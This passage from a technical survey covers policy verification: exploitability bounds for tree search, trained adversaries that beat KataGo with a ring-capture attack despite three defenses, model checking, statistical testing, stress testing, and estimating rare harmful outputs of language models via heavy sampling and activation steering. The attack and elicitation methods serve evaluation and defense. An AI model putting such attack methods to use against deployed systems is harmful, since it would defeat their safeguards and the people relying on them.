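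The remedy is to pass each node's average reward, instead of its latest one, up to its parent. With this change, any Hannan-consistent rule that keeps exploring every action converges to an equilibrium. If each rule has a remaining regret of up to ε and the game has D stages, no player can gain more than 2D(D + 1)ε in the limit by changing strategy. With five stages and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.6 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

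Without averaging, convergence needs an extra condition that rules out the biased sampling in the table. The bound is then (12(2ᴰ − 1) − 8D)ε, or 3.32 in the same example, which is uninformative because payoffs never exceed 1. In experiments, Exp3 and regret matching seemed to meet the condition, though nobody has proved that they do. The unaveraged search came as close to equilibrium as the averaged one and sometimes got there ten times faster. Both usually ended up much closer to equilibrium than their bounds guarantee.

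Exploration adds to exploitability. In a one-stage game with exploration rate γ, the proved limit on exploitability is 2γ, and subtracting the exploratory moves from the final strategy lowers that limit to γ. An engineer who uses one of these searches should therefore subtract the exploratory moves before deployment.

### What a failed attack proves

When nobody can compute a best response, researchers can train an attacker to look for one. For any attacker y,

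$$v-u(x,y)\ \le\ \mathrm{expl}(x),$$

so a successful attack shows that exploitability is at least a certain amount. A failed one doesn't set any upper limit. Someone who tested the rock-paper-scissors program only against constant rock and constant scissors would find no losses at all.

Testing a defense against many attackers helps, but the attackers have to suit that defense. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defenses for reinforcement learning agents and tested each against 432 versions of one attack that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of versions against one defense overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A developer who reuses the settings that broke an older system may therefore see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the new system is robust.

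### How a poor player beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with Monte-Carlo tree search. Wang and colleagues trained attackers by having them play frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker also used tree search, but it sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would. The attacker learned only from its own moves, first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones with more search. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

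The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a more serious attack. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

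| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, because its moves are bad against anyone who notices the danger to the ring. If players swap colors, a game of Go is worth half a win to each, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations was at least 0.5 − 0.027, or about 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

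Other programs had the same weakness, and a human could exploit it too. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Three defenses

Go should be a favorable case for a defender because the rules are fixed, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and a beginner can learn to avoid the trap. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and broke all of them.

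KataGo's developer had already tried a defense. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions with rings. The original attacker then won no games, but retraining it with only 8% of the computation spent on the defense raised its win rate to 92%. A different attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where the rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing.

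For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but lost to new ones. The third defense tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small patches. The researchers trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead, but it was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

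The table includes results from two pages of the project's website, *Positional adversarial training* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

| Defense | Attacker | Attacker's wins with less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Two new ring attacks | 81% and 91.5% at 512 | 4% and 5% at 4,096 |
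| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series, trained for longer | – | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The two rows for nine rounds show why a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. At 4,096 simulations, two attackers won no more than 5% of games, which might have looked like a successful defense. But a third attacker beat the same network in 42% of games at sixteen times as many simulations.

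Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because it persisted with a different network. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter a ring used against it. Ideal forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but that result doesn't cover KataGo's training, and winning against its own copies doesn't bound KataGo's regret.

The defenses gave some protection. Stopping any one known attack took little computation, and over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo. With faster ways to find varied attacks, a developer might eventually defend against enough of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest trying methods designed to approach an equilibrium, one of which has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go.

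### More search, and the position in 2026

More search lowered the attackers' win rates but did not remove the weakness. It also meant that attacks took more computing time to train, because every training game took longer. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction, so if the network misjudges rings, the search corrects the error only once it reaches far enough ahead to include the capture. Wang and colleagues note that ten million simulations take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and the attacker still won most games at that level. With only 50 games at each level, the fall from 82% to 72% could also be chance.

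KataGo's training site lists networks from March and April 2026 that are stronger than the ones in these tests, but there seems to be no published test of the ring attacks against the newer networks. Their ratings don't show whether they can resist the attacks, because the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which don't use these attacks.

A human victory in July 2026 doesn't either. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. He received a two-stone handicap, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fights and protected his lead, and the article doesn't mention a ring. The expert who copied the ring attack in the earlier study gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and still won.

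## Proving properties of random policies by model checking

A calculation can sometimes prove that a policy is safe, which failed attacks can't do. A model checker is a program that takes a complete description of a system and computes the probability of an event, such as reaching a bad state. It can do this for one finished policy, for every possible policy, or for a policy facing an opponent.

### From a policy to a set of equations

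Suppose a robot stands on a ledge of three cells, with a drop at one end and an exit at the other. In each cell its policy heads for the exit with probability 0.9 and for the drop with probability 0.1. A gust reverses one move in eight. Fixing the policy removes every choice from the MDP, so only the probabilities of moving from each state to the next remain:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

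The robot moves towards the exit with probability 0.9 × ⅞ + 0.1 × ⅛ = 0.8 and towards the drop with probability 0.2. A model of this kind, with probabilities but no choices, is a Markov chain. (If the policy depends on the history, the states of the chain are whole histories, and there may be infinitely many.)

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of ever falling from each cell, with cell 1 beside the drop. Each depends on its neighbors:

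$$x_1=0.2+0.8\,x_2,\qquad x_2=0.2\,x_1+0.8\,x_3,\qquad x_3=0.2\,x_2 .$$

Putting the third equation into the second gives 0.84x₂ = 0.2x₁, so x₂ is about 0.238x₁. The first equation then becomes x₁ = 0.2 + 0.19x₁. The risk of a fall is therefore 24.7% from cell 1, 5.9% from cell 2 and 1.2% from cell 3.

Any finite Markov chain gives one linear equation per state for the probability of reaching the bad state. The model checker first sets this probability to zero in every state that cannot lead to the bad state. Otherwise, a robot that stays in a safe state forever would give the equation x = x, which every number solves.

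If the policy is left open, the program takes the best or worst action in each state:

$$x(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')\qquad\text{or}\qquad x(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s').$$

On the ledge, the risk from cell 1 is 14.25% for a policy that always heads for the exit and 99.75% for one that always heads for the drop. These are the V_min and V_max that shields use. Every policy, random or not, has a risk between them, so no amount of training could produce one that meets a 10% threshold from that cell.

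### When to stop iterating

Large models have too many equations to solve as we just did. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), the model checkers PRISM and Storm used value iteration by default. This method starts with 1 for the bad state and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones. After k rounds, each state's value is the probability of reaching the bad state from it within k steps, so the values rise towards the true ones.

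The program usually stops when a round changes the values by less than some tolerance, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose that at each step a waiting robot falls with probability 0.0005, finishes its job with probability 0.0005, and otherwise keeps waiting. It is equally likely to fall or finish, so its risk of falling is 50%. But the first round only raises the value from 0 to 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program stops there and reports a risk of 0.05%.

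If the program measures the change relative to the current value, it stops after about 700 rounds and reports 25%, which is closer but still too low. A smaller tolerance would work for this robot but fail for one that waits longer. The error is also dangerous, because values that rise from zero understate the risk.

*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that until a few years earlier, no reliable stopping rule was known even for this basic problem, and all model checkers used rules without a guarantee. Interval iteration fixes this by adding a second set of values that starts at 1 and falls, so the true probability always lies between the two sets. For the waiting robot, the gap after k rounds is 0.999ᵏ. It drops below 0.001 after 6,905 rounds, when the bounds are about 49.95% and 50.05%.

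When the policy is open and the robot may also wait without risk, the upper value for the worst policy can stay at 1 forever, because "wait" is a loop that always passes on the old value. The program therefore has to find such loops and merge each into a single state.

*Sound Value Iteration* gets its bounds differently, by also tracking the probability that a run is still undecided. After one round, 0.1% of the waiting robot's runs have ended, half of them in a fall. Since the undecided runs face the same odds, the method immediately finds that the probability of a fall is exactly 50%. In larger models the odds differ between states, and the method uses the lowest and highest to bound the answer.

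### Policies that are neural networks

If the model has a manageable number of states, a neural network policy adds little difficulty. The program can run the network in each state to get its action probabilities, then use them to build the Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) verifies individual stochastic policies in this setting. It also describes a shortcut that checks the policy as if it always took its most probable action. This shortcut misses any risk from the less probable actions.

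A robot whose position is a continuous quantity has infinitely many states, and so infinitely many equations. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into regions. For each region they compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every action, and a region that contains all the places where that action could lead. The result is an interval MDP, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities. A model checker then lets an imaginary adversary choose where in the region the robot is and which probabilities within the ranges apply. They prove that

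$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{bad state within }k\text{ steps})\ \le\ \max_{\sigma,\tau}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma,\tau}_{\hat s}(\text{bad state within }k\text{ steps}),$$

where ŝ is a region containing s, σ picks the part of each region and τ picks the probabilities.

Randomness makes this harder, as a small example shows. Suppose a network uses softmax to choose between north and south, south is fatal, and the score for north is 3 to 5 higher than the score for south throughout a region. A deterministic policy that takes the higher score goes north everywhere in the region, and the check is finished. The stochastic policy goes south with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the difference in scores, so the probability varies from 0.7% to 4.7%. If the robot spends ten steps in the region, the adversary can choose 4.7% at every step, which gives an upper bound of 38% on the risk of death. A robot that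 stayed where the difference is 5 would have a risk of 6.5%.

Splitting the region tightens the bounds. In a part where the difference is at least 4, the ten-step bound is 17%. Splitting narrows the ranges of action probabilities but never reduces them to single values, whereas a deterministic network takes exactly one action in most small regions. Bacci and Parker found the bounds too loose to be useful without splitting, and they use sampling to choose the splits.

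Softmax causes two other difficulties. A common type of network consists of units that are either off or linear, so a solver can describe it with linear inequalities and yes-or-no variables. The exponentials in softmax can't be described this way, so Bacci and Parker had to extend the method to bound them. Softmax also gives every action a positive probability, so with four actions the program may have to follow 4¹⁰, or about a million, action sequences over ten steps. A deterministic policy would produce only one sequence if there were no wind or other chance events.

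Bacci and Parker verified policies for several standard learning tasks. Their theorem covers a fixed number of steps and assumes a known environment, which in their basic model has no randomness of its own.

### Policies that exist only as a search

Monte-Carlo tree search has no table or network that gives its action probabilities. The probability that it moves Pac-Man north is the share of all possible sets of simulations after which north has the best average. Computing this exactly is feasible only for tiny searches, and estimating it would mean running the search many times in every state. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) report in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* that the model checker Storm can typically handle up to about 10⁸ states, which is far too few for Pac-Man.

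They train a neural network to imitate the search, mainly to get faster decisions. In principle, a model checker can then examine this network. They compare four policies over 1,000 random layouts of Frozen Lake, which is small enough for exact methods.

| Policy | Games won |
|---|---|
| Exact solution | 93% |
| Network imitating the exact solution | 81% |
| Tree search | 77% |
| Network imitating the tree search | 69% |

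A network can agree with its teacher almost everywhere and still be dangerous. As Chakraborty and colleagues point out, a single wrong action beside a hole can ruin a policy that is otherwise perfect. Their training method therefore lets the network play, finds the situations where its values differ from the teacher's, adds these to the data and trains it again. In Pac-Man they used this to imitate a model checker's advice on avoiding ghosts. The resulting network stayed safe for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the advice itself. A network trained on the same number of randomly generated situations managed only 18%. (These figures come from simulated games, not from proofs.)

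Extending a proof about the imitator to the search requires a limit η on how often the two choose differently in any state. If they run side by side, the chance that they diverge within T steps is then at most Tη, so their risks differ by no more than that. With η = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the search could be at most one percentage point riskier. But an average agreement rate can't establish η, and checking every state would mean running the search everywhere, which the imitator was supposed to avoid. An engineer who wants the proof to apply has to deploy the imitator instead, which on Frozen Lake would have lowered the win rate by eight percentage points.

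### A small game in every state

When an opponent moves at the same time, the best strategy in a state may be to choose an action at random, so taking a minimum or maximum over actions is not enough. The program has to solve a small matrix game in each state. The matrix entry for each pair of actions is the average value of the states that pair can lead to.

Hide-or-run from the earlier section is simple enough to solve this way by hand. Let Vₙ be the probability that the player can guarantee getting home within n rounds. The matrix is

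| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs | 0 | 1 |
| Player hides | 1 | Vₙ₋₁ |

If the player runs with probability p, the two columns are worth 1 − p and p + (1 − p)Vₙ₋₁. Setting them equal gives

$$V_n=\frac{1}{2-V_{n-1}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_1=\tfrac12,\quad V_2=\tfrac23,\quad V_3=\tfrac34,\quad V_n=\frac{n}{n+1},$$

and with n rounds left the player should run with probability 1/(n + 1).

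The stopping problem also occurs here. Round n raises the value by 1/(n(n + 1)), which falls below the tolerance of one in a million at round 1,000. The value is then about 0.999, but the limit is 1, so the error is about a thousand times the tolerance.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, built this method into PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM that solves each matrix game by linear programming. For example, a user can ask for the highest probability with which one robot can reach its goal within ten steps without a crash, whatever a second robot does. For a fixed number of steps, the calculation is exact. For an unlimited horizon, the program stops when the relative change in the values is small, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee accuracy. The program can first find the states whose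 value is exactly 0 or 1, which would settle hide-or-run but not games with values in between. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) extends reliable stopping rules from MDPs to stochastic games, though implementing them in a tool for simultaneous moves is a separate task.

The largest model they solved, which describes users sharing a communication channel, had 3.3 million states and almost 18 million transitions, and took a little over an hour. The number of actions affected the solving time more than the number of states did. In most states of the channel model, the players had only one option. A network model with 715,000 states, and up to 16 actions for one side and 8 for the other, took nearly two hours.

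### Several equilibria

Two robots that share a corridor usually have goals that aren't directly opposed. For such cases, PRISM-games looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If there are several, it picks one with the highest sum of the two players' payoffs.

As with the two drivers at the crossing, the result holds only if both sides follow the same equilibrium. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two users of a radio channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, their messages may be lost. There are two optimal equilibria, which differ in which user waits for the other to transmit first. A model checker can correctly report that both messages will always get through in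 either equilibrium, but two separately programmed radios can still fail by following different ones.

Choosing the highest total can also make a system look better than it will be. In another of their examples, players who cooperate earn 6 and 9, while players who expect no cooperation earn 2 and 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the reported total is 15, not 6. Knowing the worst equilibrium would often be more useful for a safety requirement.

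When totals are tied, PRISM-games selects the equilibrium that is better for the first player, then the second, and otherwise selects arbitrarily. Finding all the equilibria can be slow. It took 106 minutes to find the 523,251 equilibria of one artificial game with 12 actions per player, and a large model requires such a calculation in every state and every round.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

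All these results assume exact transition probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, January 2026) extended PRISM-games to handle ranges of probabilities. It adds an imaginary player, called nature, who picks the worst probabilities within those ranges.

For each pair of actions, nature's choice is easy to compute. Suppose three next states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the player, with estimated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each uncertain by 0.05. Nature starts from the lowest allowed probabilities, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05. It then adds as much of the remaining 0.15 as it can to the worst state, and the rest to the next worst. The probabilities become 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which lowers the expected value from 0.75 to 0.70. The program then solves the matrix game with these lower values.

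When the players' goals are directly opposed, nature, which picks the probabilities, can join the opponent's side, so the problem is an ordinary two-player game. The value is the same whether nature picks before or after the players move, as He and Parker prove. When the players seek an equilibrium instead, nature becomes a third player who tries to reduce the other two's total payoff, and the calculation is much slower.

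| Model | States | Time with exact probabilities | Time with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on a grid, opposed goals | 20,450 | 16 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Shared channel, opposed goals | 2.2 million | 78 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Robots on a grid, equilibrium | 20,450 | 9 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Shared channel with a deadline, equilibrium | 413,035 | 4 seconds | 55 minutes |

Ranges sometimes save time because the values converge in fewer rounds, as in the second row.

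There may also be no single pair of strategies that is an equilibrium in every game within the ranges, even if each game has an equilibrium of its own. When such a pair exists, the calculation gives the worst case for the players' total, but one player may do worse under other probabilities.

The published result for the first model in the table should be treated with caution. In this model, a robot tries to minimize the expected cost of reaching its goal. Using ranges lowered this cost from 13.15 to 12.84, although nature working against the robot could only have raised it. The program may always have nature lower the value, which would help a player trying to minimize it. Anyone who uses the program to verify a minimum probability of harm should check whether nature works for or against the player.

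As in the robust methods in earlier sections, the ranges cover only transitions already in the model, and each range must have a lower bound above zero.

### Learning the game from data

The ranges have to come from somewhere. In September 2026, He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, described an algorithm that estimates them by playing the game. After n visits to a state and pair of actions, the total error in the estimated probabilities is, with high confidence, at most

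$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac2n\,\ln\frac{2^{|S|}-2}{\delta_n}},\qquad\text{and the algorithm stops once}\qquad \tfrac12 R H^{2}\alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

for every such pair. Here |S| is the number of states, R the largest reward per step, H the horizon, and δₙ a small share of the allowed failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then returns strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, or correctly reports that no exact equilibrium of the required kind exists.

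Such certainty takes a lot of data. For a game with four states, four pairs of actions, a horizon of three steps, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 580,000 visits to each pair in each state. In the experiments, a game of this size took 5.9 million sampled runs, and the hardest game took 43 million. Choosing actions at random instead of steering towards rarely visited situations raised the number of runs for the hardest game to 730 million. An ε of 0.2 is far too coarse for most safety requirements, and ε = 0.02 would take at least a hundred times as many visits.

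The algorithm also controls both players while it learns, so it can't learn from a real opponent. It has to know in advance which transitions are possible and be able to reach every situation that matters. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the strategies it returns, not the actions it takes while learning. To estimate the effect of a fatal pair of actions, it would try that pair hundreds of thousands of times, so it should learn in a simulator.

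In hide-or-run, which has no exact equilibrium, the algorithm returned a strategy that hides 99.9% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, since the algorithm doesn't have to detect every game without an equilibrium.

### When the policy keeps changing

A proof about a policy applies only to the probabilities the policy had when it was checked. Suppose a model checker has confirmed that the robot on the ledge has a risk of 24.7% from cell 1, which meets a threshold of 25%. Further training then lowers the robot's probability of heading for the exit from 0.9 to 0.8. The risk rises to 36.6%, which exceeds the threshold, but the old proof doesn't show this.

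An engineer can repeat the proof after every update and hold back the new policy until the check is complete. This works if the time between updates is much longer than the time a check takes. If the agent learns at every step, an exact check must instead treat everything the agent has learned as part of the state. The agent and its learning rule then form a single Markov chain, but for a neural network this chain has a different state for every setting of the weights, which is far too many to examine.

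Checking a range of action probabilities can cover many future policies at once. If the robot always heads for the exit with probability at least 0.85, its risk from cell 1 is at most 30.5%, no matter what it learns from or how its policy changes within that limit. This bound is looser than the one for the frozen policy, and another component, such as a shield, has to enforce the limit on every update.

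## Estimating failure rates by sampling

When a policy is too large for an exact calculation, an engineer can run the agent many times and count the failures. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking, and *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys its early development. The method requires only a way to generate runs, and it works for both tree search and neural networks. However, the result holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

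### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of a failure and p̂ the share of n runs that fail. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}} .$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}} .$$

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. Halving the error quadruples that number. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) calculates that an error of one in a million at 99.9% confidence takes 3.8 trillion runs.

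Hoeffding's formula is wasteful for rare failures because it allows for a failure rate near 50%, where samples vary most. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The calculation is simplest when no run fails. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

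$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 clean runs, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%. At 90% confidence, the bound for n clean runs is about 2.3/n. *SignalCount* (2026) uses the same value of 2.3 to estimate how many records in a database match a rare description.

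The interval in most textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when no run fails. A program that used it could report a risk of exactly zero after a single successful run. Budde and colleagues found that many tools use approximations of this type, so their results are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows.

### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose that a robot's true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, and a company wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. If the company passes the robot only when it completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the robot will wrongly pass 5% of the time. If a run fails, the company may be tempted to keep testing until the 95% bound drops below 0.1%, which takes about 4,700 runs with one failure, 6,300 with two, or 7,800 with three. Each of these results would be valid if the company had fixed that number of runs in advance.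 But giving the robot all four chances to pass raises the probability of wrongly passing it to about 11%. If the company sets no limit on the number of runs, the robot is certain to pass eventually.

Testing many versions has a similar effect. If 20 versions each have a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one completes 3,000 runs without failing is 64%.

Budde and colleagues describe the same error in programs that stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. A lucky sample with few failures gives a narrower interval, so the program tends to stop when its estimate is too low.

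The simplest correction is to fix the number of runs beforehand. A tester who wants to look more than once can divide δ among the looks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half as much each time after that. This keeps the total within 5%, but passing at the first look takes about 3,700 clean runs instead of 3,000. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step method, which spends part of δ on a rough estimate and then calculates how many more runs are needed. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses intervals that are valid at every number of runs simultaneously, so a tester may stop at any time.

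### Learning, searching and facing an opponent

These calculations assume independent runs of one fixed policy. If a robot learns from each run, 3,000 runs without a failure are runs of 3,000 slightly different policies, and the company may deploy yet another. An engineer can freeze the policy before the test. Otherwise, each run has to cover the robot's whole working life, including its learning, and the test needs 3,000 simulated lifetimes. The engineer also has to repeat the test after each new training run.

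A planner that searches before each move follows a different policy when it has less time to search, so a test with 10,000 simulations per move doesn't apply to a slower computer that manages 1,000. Testing is also slow. At one second per move and 100 moves per run, 3,000 runs take three and a half days on one computer, and 3 million take almost ten years.

Most tests on this scale need a simulator, and a planner may use the same simulator to search for actions. If that simulator leaves out ice, the planner chooses the icy bridge and the test records no falls.

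Finally, the measured failure rate applies only to the way the opponent's moves were chosen during the test. Suppose that a guard robot always fails against one of 10,000 possible break-in plans, and the test picks plans at random. The robot then has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, although an intruder who discovers the right plan succeeds every time. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) avoids fixing the opponent's moves in advance. It uses samples to bound each transition probability, and a program can then compute the worst case from those bounds. But this requires data on every relevant state and action, which removes much of the advantage of sampling.

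### Making rare failures common

Suppose that a drone crashes only if three gusts in a row hit it at a certain corner, and each gust has a probability of 1%. The risk is one in a million. In importance sampling, the tester makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the true probability of run x and Q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, then

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ fails}\}\right],$$

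where the indicator **1** is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. Q must give a positive probability to every failure that is possible under P.

If the tester raises the probability of each gust to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash then counts as (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, so the estimate averages out to the correct rate of one in a million. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 8% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million runs for the same accuracy.

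The method works well here because the tester knows how the drone crashes. Suppose a brake fault, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, also causes a crash, and the tester leaves that probability unchanged. The true risk is now 11 in a million, but 99% of 1,000-run tests include no brake fault and give an estimate of about one in a million. The estimate is correct on average because the rare test that includes a fault gives a far higher figure. A company that runs only one test, however, will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low.

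Splitting leaves the probabilities alone and divides the path to failure into stages. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the general formula. If a score s measures how close a run is to failure, and L₁ < … < L_K are rising levels of which the last means failure, then

$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big),\qquad L_0=-\infty .$$

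For the drone, the score is the number of consecutive gusts. The tester starts 1,000 runs, of which about ten meet the first gust. The program copies those ten until it has 1,000 again, continues them to see which meet a second gust, and repeats this for the third. Multiplying the three observed shares, each about 1%, gives an estimate of about one in a million. The standard error is about 57% of the true value, but 3,000 ordinary runs would almost never include three consecutive gusts. Splitting can't help with the brake fault because that fault has no intermediate stages.

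### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as an opponent. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up an MDP in which an agent chooses the disturbances, such as gusts or other pilots' maneuvers, and receives these rewards:

- ln P(disturbance | state) for each step before the end
- a large bonus if the run ends in a failure
- minus the distance by which the system avoided a failure, if it did

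Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the agent can cause a failure, it scores highest by finding the most likely failure. For the drone, the three gusts score 3 × ln 0.01 = −13.8 and the brake fault scores ln 0.00001 = −11.5, so an ideal search returns the brake fault.

Searching for the likeliest crash doesn't estimate the failure rate, because many less likely crashes can add up to a much larger risk. If the likeliest crash has a probability of one in 100,000, but a thousand other combinations of events with a probability of one in a million each also cause a crash, the total risk is about 0.1%, a hundred times as high. A search that finds no crash is only weak evidence of safety, as is a trained attacker that never wins.

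Aviation provides an example of both kinds of test. ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues report how often simulated encounters led to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Rate with TCAS | Rate with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
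| LLCEM, a model learned from US radar data | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% |

ACAS X did better on all three sets, but its failure rate was about 100 times higher on SA01 than on LLCEM. A failure rate means little without a description of the situations it averages over. The formula used to bound the error also matters. For the first row, if the encounters were independent and equally weighted, Hoeffding's inequality would allow an error of 0.056 percentage points, which is larger than the rates themselves, while an exact interval would allow about 0.001.

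Lee and colleagues then applied adaptive stress testing to an earlier ACAS X prototype. They drew 100 starting situations from LLCEM and ran a tree search of 2,000 iterations on each. The search, which chose the pilots' maneuvers, found a near-collision in 18 of them. That 18% is the search's success rate, and a near-collision may still have been possible in the other 82.

The search showed how the system could fail. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. The researchers reported such patterns to the developers. For self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovers likelier failures than tree search, and more efficiently.

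### Rare outputs of language models

A language model with a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer would pass any ordinary test. At a billion requests a day, it would give one such answer a day on average, and would have a 99.9% chance of giving at least one in a given week. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of requests by the failure probability, but warns that this assumes independent requests and fixed conditions.

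*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. Wrongly flagging one in 10,000 harmless answers would be enough to mark 63% of the requests as having a harmful answer.

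Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model. They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for one of 25 paraphrases it was 28%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in real use, where wording varies.

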